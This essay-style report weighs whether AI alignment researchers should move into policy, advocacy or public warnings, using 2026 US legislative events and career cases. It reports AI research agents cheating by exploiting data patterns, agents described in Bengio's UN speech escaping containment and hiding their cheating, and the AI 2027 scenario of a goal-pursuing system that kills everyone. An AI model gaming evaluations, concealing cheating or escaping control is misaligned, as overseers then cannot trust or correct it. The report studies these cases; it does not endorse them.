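Professional lobbyists still work mostly with officials, but some advocates think the movement also needs organisers and public support. In spring 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest men carrying signs full of in-jokes. Outside the field, many people disliked AI intensely but worried more about jobs, children and surveillance than about extinction. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI.

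Some plans for AI safety advocacy do not require many alignment researchers. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with groups with other complaints. John Sherman, a video producer who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, wanted ordinary people to talk to their neighbours about it. Akshyae Singh started an eight-week fellowship for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

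*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) is by a senior adviser to the advocacy group Guardrails Alliance who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York. It argues that any law strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI companies' profits. It concludes that campaigners should expect the companies to resist, including those that present themselves as responsible, and should use the methods that unions and the populist left have long used against corporate power.

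This position leaves a smaller role for researchers who hope to win over their employers. It also depends on the assumption that companies will fight any serious limit. OpenAI and Anthropic did endorse the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, but that is weak evidence that they would accept a law that cost them money.

Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported a more forceful version of this approach. In October, a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Researchers can add little to such a threat, because its force depends on money and voters.

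The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would neglect extinction risk while trying to satisfy everyone else. Halting data centre construction, for example, may be popular without making AI much safer. He also thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will decide what the law contains. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) rejects the worry that partisan groups will turn the other side against AI safety, arguing that a popular cause makes the politicians who adopt it look better.

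Part of this disagreement is about who has the power to slow AI down. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the agreement of probably fewer than ten people would be enough. If so, an expert with access to some of them may matter more than broad public pressure. But politicians and company leaders also respond to voters and customers, so public pressure may make those few people willing to agree.

Organisers may also be short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots work arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is. Gates used to do this work full-time and compiled the post with the organisations that would benefit. Donors can pay organisers without taking anyone away from alignment, so a shortage of money does not by itself imply a need for researchers.

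### What technical knowledge adds to each task

Technical knowledge probably adds most to drafting. A lawyer knows how courts will read a clause, but may not notice that it misses the danger or requires something nobody can measure. For example, a bill that required tests only before a model's public release would do nothing about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. A researcher can point this out in an afternoon without becoming a legislative drafter, because a policy specialist can take her comment to the lawyers and follow the text from there. Green-Lowe thinks 10 to 20% of the governance community should work on drafting and related preparation. He is less interested in debates over exactly how much computing power should bring a model under a law, because many ideas have never been turned into a draft bill.

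Testimony at a hearing depends more on who is speaking. Legislators can ask unexpected questions, and a researcher can describe what she saw in an experiment and how confident she is in the result, while an advocate would have to report someone else's work. Advocates are still useful beforehand, since they know which committee is interested and can suggest questions for its members to ask. Testifying takes a few days, so a researcher can do it and go back to her job. A researcher may be the wrong witness on how a law would affect workers or courts.

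Most briefings require only basic knowledge. In December 2024 Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following February his group met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's reasoning from its internal workings, and in April an official asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. A well-prepared advocate can handle all of this. According to Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), the British campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year after cold-emailing politicians. A researcher adds more when staff already understand the basics and want to know whether to believe a company's claims, and her experience may also help them decide whom to trust.

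People can campaign well without any research background. Encode, an advocacy group whose founder started it at 15, helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, according to an interview posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi. But campaigners can leave out the technical merits of a bill. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes advertisements by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, against a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan. The bill offered real safety gains but would have overridden many state AI laws. The advertisements attacked the override and did not mention the safety gains. A researcher on the staff could have explained what the bill would achieve, although the group might have run the same advertisements anyway.

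Organising needs the least technical knowledge. A parent worried about chatbots at school, or a worker worried about losing a job, is more likely to listen to a neighbour or a union representative than to a stranger who explains how models deceive their testers. Organisers need accurate leaflets and someone to call with hard questions, and one researcher could help many local groups this way in her spare time. As a full-time organiser, she would rarely use her research knowledge, and she would have to learn from skilled organisers how to recruit volunteers and run meetings.

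## What research loses when a researcher leaves

When an alignment researcher takes a policy job, the field loses the research she would have done, minus whatever her replacement does. If she supervised junior researchers, it also loses some of their work, since they may pick weaker projects or stay stuck for longer without her. The policy side gains what she achieves there, minus what another hire would have achieved in the same post. Her move pays if that gain is bigger than the loss:

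P − P′ > (1 − s)W + J

P is the value of her policy work, and P′ is the value of the work that whoever would otherwise have had the post would have done. W is the value of her own research, s is the share of that value a replacement would supply, and J is the value of the work her juniors lose. Both sides have to be in the same unit, such as reductions in the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can measure either precisely. The condition is still useful for comparing people, because s and J differ a great deal between a newcomer and someone who runs a team.

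### The shortage of senior supervisors

In the 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025, hiring managers and research leads described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so even organisations with money to spare turned juniors away and looked for people who could set their own research agenda from the start. When a senior researcher leaves, their juniors lose a supervisor, and some newcomers may never get a job in the field. Internal headcount rules also kept some large organisations from hiring, even though they had room for more people.

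MATS trains newcomers, so it had little reason to exaggerate how many there already are. Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is hiring and reported the same shortage of experienced researchers. It started with a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Resolution admitted that it may worsen the shortage by competing with other employers for experienced researchers.

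How easily an employer can replace a researcher also depends on the work she did. An earlier MATS report, based on 31 interviews in 2024, sorted researchers into three types (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Connectors find new research directions, Iterators run experiments quickly, and Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate. Employers can find Amplifiers in many other fields. They can also recruit Iterators from outside AI safety, although training them may take six months or more. Recruiting Connectors from outside is nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by spending years doing it with others.

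However, few employers were looking for Connectors in 2024. A small research group usually forms around one founder's idea and needs people to test it, so the group is most at risk when the founder leaves. Paul Christiano, whom the report names as a typical Connector, left the Alignment Research Center for the US government in April 2024. The Center survived, and in 2026 Resolution described it as growing.

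### The break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a senior researcher produces 1 unit of research a year, and a replacement would restore half of it if she left. She supervises four juniors who produce 0.5 units each, and each would produce a fifth less without her. A junior researcher also produces 0.5 units, but a replacement would restore 90% of it, and she supervises nobody.

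| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 1 | 0.5 |
| Own research lost after replacement | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Juniors' research lost | 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Total loss per year | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The senior researcher's move therefore has to achieve 18 times as much as the junior's, after subtracting what another hire would have done in each post. This ratio falls to 10 if a colleague takes over the four juniors without any loss, and rises to 28 if the employer cannot replace the senior researcher.

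Hiring a replacement can also help the employer more than the field. A company that replaces a senior researcher by hiring from a university group leaves that group with a vacancy. The field recovers only when someone in the resulting chain of hires takes on research she would not otherwise have done. Because so few senior people are available, a replacement probably makes up a smaller share of the lost research for the field than for the employer.

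In this example, research loses eighteen times as much when the senior researcher leaves as when the junior does, but officials are also more likely to listen to senior researchers. A junior who wins a place on a policy fellowship may mostly displace another applicant of similar ability. If her policy work is worth 0.3 units and the next applicant's would have been worth 0.27, she adds 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 that research loses. If a well-known senior researcher achieves 2 units in a post where the next candidate would have achieved 0.8, she adds 1.2, which is more than the 0.9 that research loses. On these figures the senior should go and the junior should stay, even though research loses little when the junior leaves. The junior should go too if the fellowship would otherwise have left the place empty, as at least a few policy programmes have done, because then all 0.3 units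 count.

Moves that take little time are also easier to justify. A senior researcher who spends one week a year advising legislators gives up about 2% of her working time and continues to supervise junior researchers.

### MIRI's researchers after 2024

MIRI's leaders had lost hope that agent foundations research, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, would pay off in time. MIRI considered giving its agent foundations team different work, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal status and raise its own money, before parting with the team at the end of June 2024.

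Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that before his team broke up, discussions about its future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He then applied for grants and looked for a job. In August he had been out of work for over a month and had no funding.

The team members nevertheless continued their research. Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, with others, wrote *Factored space models*, which came out in December 2024. It concerns variables that are independent because of the process that produced them. Two coin tosses are independent however biased the coins are, whereas other variables may be independent only because certain probabilities happen to cancel out. The paper defines the first kind precisely and proves that the definition covers exactly those variables that stay independent whatever probabilities the underlying factors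 have. Since the paper came out five months after the break-up, much of the work was probably done at MIRI. Eisenstat later published a theory of how minds form concepts, called condensation.

By September 2026 Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat were working together again, this time at Resolution. Jeremy Gillen, who joined them with Kaarel Hänni, wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they would continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their projects include condensation, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. Gillen, like MIRI, considers work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical research. The team still does the research because it sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will need.

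MIRI lost a whole research team, but the field lost only some months of the researchers' time and perhaps some of the benefit of their two years working together. The team plans to hire interns and junior staff only later, so it has had little chance to train successors.

The people at MIRI who gave up alignment research were mainly its leaders, including Soares and Yudkowsky. They were so pessimistic about that research that, by their own estimate, little was lost when they stopped, and almost any useful policy work would justify the move. Someone who values agent foundations as highly as Gillen does would estimate a greater loss.

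### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment within four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, highly capable AI were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His count covered more than the Superalignment team, and he made it after leaving the company. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

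Several of those who left, including Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns, went to Anthropic, where work continued on one of the team's main lines of research, weak-to-strong supervision. This research tests whether a weak model can train a stronger one to outperform it, as a stand-in for the problem people will have when they supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Burns had led a study of it in 2023. At Anthropic, Leike and Kirchner kept working on it and, with Joe Benton and others, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues).

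OpenAI's loss was therefore much larger than the field's. That loss could still make the world less safe, because OpenAI went on building frontier models with fewer people to study their dangers. The field may also have lost some variety. Resolution thinks safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and moving people between companies does little to change that.

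Two members of the team left alignment research more clearly. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then wrote a widely read series of essays about the race to build advanced AI and founded an investment fund. Burns had left Anthropic by the spring of 2026, when the US Commerce Department picked him to lead CAISI, its centre for testing AI models. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department changed its mind during his onboarding and chose Chris Fall instead. Anyone considering a political appointment should therefore multiply the good she expects to do by the chance of getting and keeping the post.

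OpenAI has dissolved other teams since, but their names can be misleading. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026, had the job of promoting the company's stated mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web, however, called it the successor to Superalignment. All seven members moved to other teams at OpenAI, and the change may not have set back alignment research at all.

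### Whether alignment research sped up AI

A researcher's departure is a smaller loss if her work was also making AI more dangerous. In August 2026, Richard Ngo argued in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers had done so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism.

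His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano, Irving and Leike saw this as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. It also turned awkward language models into assistants that people wanted to use. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger trained only on examples. Several alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that searched the internet, partly because they hoped that looking things up would make it more honest. OpenAI built ChatGPT using many of WebGPT's methods and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code. ChatGPT's success then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

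Ngo finds the same pattern at the other two leading companies. DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. He helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

Christiano had already defended his work on RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. Ngo responds to the first point that raters preferred the much smaller model trained with RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that this comparison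 probably makes RLHF look better than it is, because the small model had been trained to please those raters. Ngo responds to the second point that safety researchers have used similar reasoning to justify speeding up computing, algorithms and investment, which leaves nothing to slow progress down later.

The head of Anthropic's oversight team thought Ngo's recommendations would hold science back by limiting which questions researchers could ask and steering them away from simple methods. Ngo denied that he wanted to restrict questions. He wants more research aimed at explaining surprising behaviour, and less aimed only at finding out whether a technique will work in the short term. Another participant pointed out that companies will fix obvious problems anyway, because those problems embarrass them or put off customers. If so, a researcher who fixes such a problem a year early adds little,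 so her departure would be a small loss to research.

In the invented example, suppose all alignment research is worth half as much because it also speeds up AI. The loss when the senior researcher leaves falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the loss when the junior leaves falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Both moves become easier to justify, but the senior's new work still has to achieve 18 times as much as the junior's. If the research does more harm than good, the field gains when a researcher leaves, even if she does nothing useful afterwards. But whoever replaces her will do much of the same harm, which reduces the gain.

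It would be a mistake, however, to discount the loss equally for every researcher. Ngo praises Anthropic's early interpretability research and is enthusiastic about agent foundations. On his view, research would lose little if someone left whose methods mainly make current models more useful, but losing Garrabrant would matter about as much as it would without the discount. He also says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His stronger claim is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

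Past effects are also a poor guide to a decision made now, because work such as RLHF can't be undone. The decision depends on the work a researcher would do next. Ngo expects two current lines of alignment research to speed up AI again: methods for judging work that people cannot yet check, and the automation of alignment research. Irving has written that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thinks the benefits outweigh the risks in many cases, but he felt uneasy relying on that argument day to day.

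### Coming back to research

The field loses much less when a researcher spends two years in government and then returns than when she leaves for good. In the invented example, the field loses 0.9 units for each year she is away, so two years away add up to 1.8 units, plus the time she needs to catch up. If she never returns, the yearly loss continues for as long as she would have stayed.

Irving's return shows that a senior researcher can come back, and that colleagues may follow him. But most of his work at the UK institute was technical, so he had little to catch up on. Thomas Larsen, who left MIRI to lobby, later moved to forecasting and writing instead of returning to alignment research. These are only two people, but the difference between them is to be expected, since lobbying does not keep research skills current.

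Well-known researchers can return to research more easily because of how employers hire. The employers who spoke to MATS Research trusted recommendations from respected colleagues who had worked with a candidate more than they trusted interviews, credentials or even publications. A senior researcher has many such colleagues, while a junior researcher who left after one project may have only one mentor who remembers her. She may therefore find it harder to return, even though the field loses little when she leaves.

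Skills also go out of date. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to write whole features on their own. A researcher returning after three years away would have to learn these new methods, although her sense of which questions matter should last longer than her coding habits.

The loss also depends on which government post a researcher takes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. A researcher there can still do useful tests, but colleagues elsewhere cannot build on them and a future employer cannot read them, so the field loses most of the work's value until the government releases it.

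### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now take over some of the work that researchers leave behind. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. The researchers scored each method from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

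The agents did better when people gave each of them a different starting direction. When they chose for themselves, they soon settled on a few similar ideas. They also found ways to cheat, such as exploiting accidental patterns in the data. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

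In a broader test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, one at a time. On deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

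However, Claude mostly refined known methods. Nearly all (98%) of its proposals for flattery used the same published technique. It also needed a benchmark to aim at, and Anthropic noted that some kinds of misbehaviour are too rare or too new to have one. So someone still has to notice a new danger and work out how to measure it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such measurements to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

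The people MATS Research interviewed expected much the same division of labour. They thought organisations would, within two to five years, need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and put more value on judgement about what to study and whether to trust the results. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors accepted. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, though few had wanted to hire one in 2024. MATS has not systematically checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts have no track record.

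If they are right, automation widens the gap between losing a junior and losing a senior. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents raise the share of a junior's work that a replacement can supply from 90% to 98%. Losing the junior then reduces output by 0.01 units instead of 0.05. Suppose also that the senior directs agents that produce another 2 units, and that a fifth of this would be lost without her judgement. Losing her now reduces output by 1.3 units, 130 times as much as losing the junior. The gap would shrink again if AI learned to choose research questions well. When Resolution launched in 2026, it thought models had much less of this judgement than the best human researchers, but it saw no reason in principle why they could not acquire it.

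Fewer junior jobs would also mean fewer people learning to become senior researchers. The example counts only the junior researchers' work lost in a given year, so it leaves out the supervisors they might have become. How much this matters depends on how long the field will need human supervisors. If AI takes over supervision within three years, the field loses little future supervision by not training a junior who would have needed five years to become a supervisor.

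Automation also affects which work can wait. Little is lost by giving up experiments now if agents could run them cheaply in two years, whereas a bill that Congress may pass next session has to be influenced before then. This is a reason for researchers who mainly run experiments to move into policy, but a weaker one for those who study whether people can trust research done by AI. Resolution warns that mistakes can be very hard to catch wherever the work depends on judgement, and people need better ways to catch them before they hand more of the research over to AI.

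## Whether researchers who speak out change policy and public opinion

A researcher's warning reduces the danger from AI only if people notice it, some of them hold power, those people act differently because of it, and their actions help. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, a warning would succeed about one time in 16. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 met the first two conditions within days.

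### Coxon and the Senate bill

The post in which Coxon announced his resignation had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, but members of Congress clearly read it. Three days after the resignation, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of them, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu pushed his existing bill requiring developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and leaders of the Republican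 majority showed little urgency.

The boldest claim about Coxon's influence concerns a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) wrote that his resignation had largely motivated the bill, citing people who had spoken to the news site Semafor. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further and credited Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together.

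Semafor's story gives less support to either claim. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, opened by describing lawmakers as jolted awake, but said the bill was already in the works. Other reports show that it was at least several weeks old. In July the same three senators had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, according to Newsquawk, a market news service summarising a Punchbowl News story. On 30 July Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to the regulatory news service MLex.

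Coxon therefore did not start the talks, but he may have revived them. A dispute with Anthropic had put the bill on hold in July, and by 10 September the senators hoped to introduce it the following week. However, Klobuchar had promised to act in September anyway.

The new momentum did not last. On 11 September, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described difficulties ahead after Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns. Five days later, Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). Kennedy thought his own narrow proposal, a kill switch that companies would control, was the only feasible one in the near term. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were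 pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own proposal, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By 29 September, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Public warnings are least useful in getting legislators to agree on a bill's text. In July Anthropic had wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. A warning about extinction makes senators keener to pass something, but it does not help them settle a dispute like that. Someone who had worked on testing or disclosure inside a company could have helped more with the details, though in private rather than before an audience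 of millions.

Congress was also running out of time. On 21 July, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). When Coxon resigned, the House was due to sit for just a few more days before the election. Eleven AI bills had already cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

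### Federal policy by early December

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress on 4 December, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

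The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest, putting government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline on 19 November, announced in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

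One provision in the draft bill is better evidence of researchers' influence than the general alarm in September. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Employees of the companies had asked the government in July to prepare for this policy, known as pacing, and Joe Benton had argued for it when he left Anthropic. Legislators were unlikely to think of limiting the speed of AI research by themselves, as they might have with kill switches or product liability. But the idea could have reached the bill by several routes. By September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was also willing to see global standards slow the advance of capabilities, so the provision doesn't show that Coxon or any other individual researcher was responsible.

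The White House has moved faster than Congress. In early October it announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, which has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Both steps came after Coxon's resignation, but the shift had begun by June, when a presidential order told agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models. The scheme was formally voluntary, but according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

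### Daniel Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, is also a borderline case because he worked on governance there rather than technical experiments. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, although refusing put at risk shares worth most of his family's wealth. Soon after the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel people's shares and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

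Few other acts by an insider have had such a direct result. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Kokotajlo, because Vox also had leaked documents whose contents embarrassed OpenAI. The result was also limited to one company's contracts. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI employee, William Saunders, publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

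Kokotajlo then led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. In it, an American company automates its own AI research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. The company's staff find signs that their most advanced system is pursuing goals of its own. In one ending, they press on for fear of losing the race, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and build a system they can control, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

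Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Two months later the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan did call for research on interpretability and control, but many other people had also been asking for that.

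Vance took the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but the scenario he had read describes both a machine that escapes control and a race with China, and a politician can conclude from it that America should develop AI faster. Kokotajlo could get the scenario to the vice-president but could not control which lesson he drew from it. Nothing on record links the scenario to a particular government decision, though private advice in the White House would leave no public trace.

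The scenario also reached many people who would not read a long forecast. A video about it by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, drew millions of views within months.

### Bengio at the Security Council

Yoshua Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. In the text, published on 23 September as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He replied that many independent experts had confirmed the behaviour, a point that a company executive could not have made as convincingly.

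He proposed requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before releasing it. Developers would also need licences and liability insurance, as in other dangerous industries, and would report security incidents under a common definition. He wanted international agreements to guarantee the technical safeguards.

World leaders called for control of frontier AI at the United Nations that same week, and Bengio said in the speech that he was encouraged by their statements. At least some of the statements therefore came before the speech, so it cannot have caused them. He may have influenced leaders earlier, through years of advising governments.

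Yoshua Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council is unlikely to lead to a binding resolution, because any of the five permanent members can veto one, and they include the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI developers. The speech could still help more slowly, by giving diplomats from other countries a list of demands to repeat. It took very little away from research, since Bengio continued to run LawZero.

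### Robert Miles and the value of video

Robert Miles was a research student in computer science at the University of Nottingham when he began explaining AI safety on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. He started his own channel on the subject in 2017. He had no established career in alignment research to give up, so the field lost at most a potential researcher. He mostly explains technical ideas in plain language, such as why a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off, and leaves viewers to decide what governments should do.

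Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate in 2025 how much such videos achieve for their cost, in *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute. They work out how many minutes people spent watching, multiply this by three weights, and divide by the cost:

value per dollar = (views × length × share watched × a × f × m) / cost

Here *a* is the quality of the audience (higher if viewers are influential), *f* is how faithfully the video conveys its message, and *m* is how closely that message matches what Abramovitch and Chen think people need to hear about AI safety.

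An invented comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a popular video costs $50,000, and 500,000 people watch 40% of its 20 minutes. That is 4 million minutes, or 80 per dollar. A specialist podcast costs $20,000, and 20,000 people listen to half of its 60 minutes. That is 600,000 minutes, or 30 per dollar. If the last two weights are the same for both, the video ranks higher unless a minute of the podcast audience's attention is weighted more than about 2.7 times as heavily (80 ÷ 30). An analyst who thinks policymakers' aides listen to the podcast could easily choose a weight of five, which would reverse the ranking.

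The three weights are judgements, and multiplying them compounds any error. If each could be half or twice its true value, the result could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the right one. The measure also uses averages, so it does not show what another dollar would achieve with a producer who already has all the money they can use. Its most doubtful step is to measure only attention, so a minute counts the same whether the viewer forgets the video, writes to a senator or takes up alignment research.

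Recruitment may be the most valuable of those outcomes, and it could be measured by surveying people entering the field about what first interested them. Political effects are much harder to trace. The estimate is more useful for choosing between two similar channels than for deciding whether a researcher should become a video maker, because her research output can't be measured in viewer minutes.

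### Other causes of the political shift in 2026

Credit for an outcome depends on how likely it was anyway. If an event had a chance *b* of happening with a researcher's warning and *a* without it, the researcher's share of the credit is (*b* − *a*) / *b*. Suppose a serious bipartisan bill had a 60% chance of appearing by December 2026 without Coxon, and 75% with him. His share would then be 0.15 / 0.75, or a fifth. Nobody knows the real values, but the events of the summer suggest that *a* was already fairly high.

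Some legislators acted because of what AI systems had done in the security incidents, not because a researcher had resigned. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their kill switch bill in July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, as the policy newsletter The Framework (2026) reported. In September Hawley planned a Senate investigation of that attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions about it.

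Other politicians were working on AI policy before the public knew of the attack. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Mark Warner unveiled a package that included safety testing before release, so he must have prepared it earlier. Within days of Coxon's resignation, LaCasse reported that Newsom had signed California's new laws on independent checks of AI models and on AI auditors, which had to pass the legislature first.

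Company leaders asked for regulation too. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring outside testing and giving the government power to block high-risk deployments. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, to urge them to pass basic safety legislation. OpenAI may have been responding to him, but a request from the industry makes it easier for a hesitant legislator to support regulation, whatever prompted it. Representative Greg Landsman told Solender that everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation.

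Campaign groups used the resignation in their own advocacy. Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* linked it to earlier departures and to the summer's incidents. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right also asked the White House to publish its voluntary security framework for AI. This makes it harder to separate Coxon's influence from that of the groups, because they needed news to campaign on and Coxon needed people who would keep talking to legislators after the press coverage ended.

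In *The AI Wars Come to Ravenna*, an article about a state election in Seattle, Cheadle (2026) listed Coxon's resignation, AI cyberattacks and nationwide protests against data centres as signs that AI had become a mainstream political issue. Most of the protesters' complaints were not about extinction, but a politician who wants to please them may also vote for a safety bill.

### Money and the midterm elections

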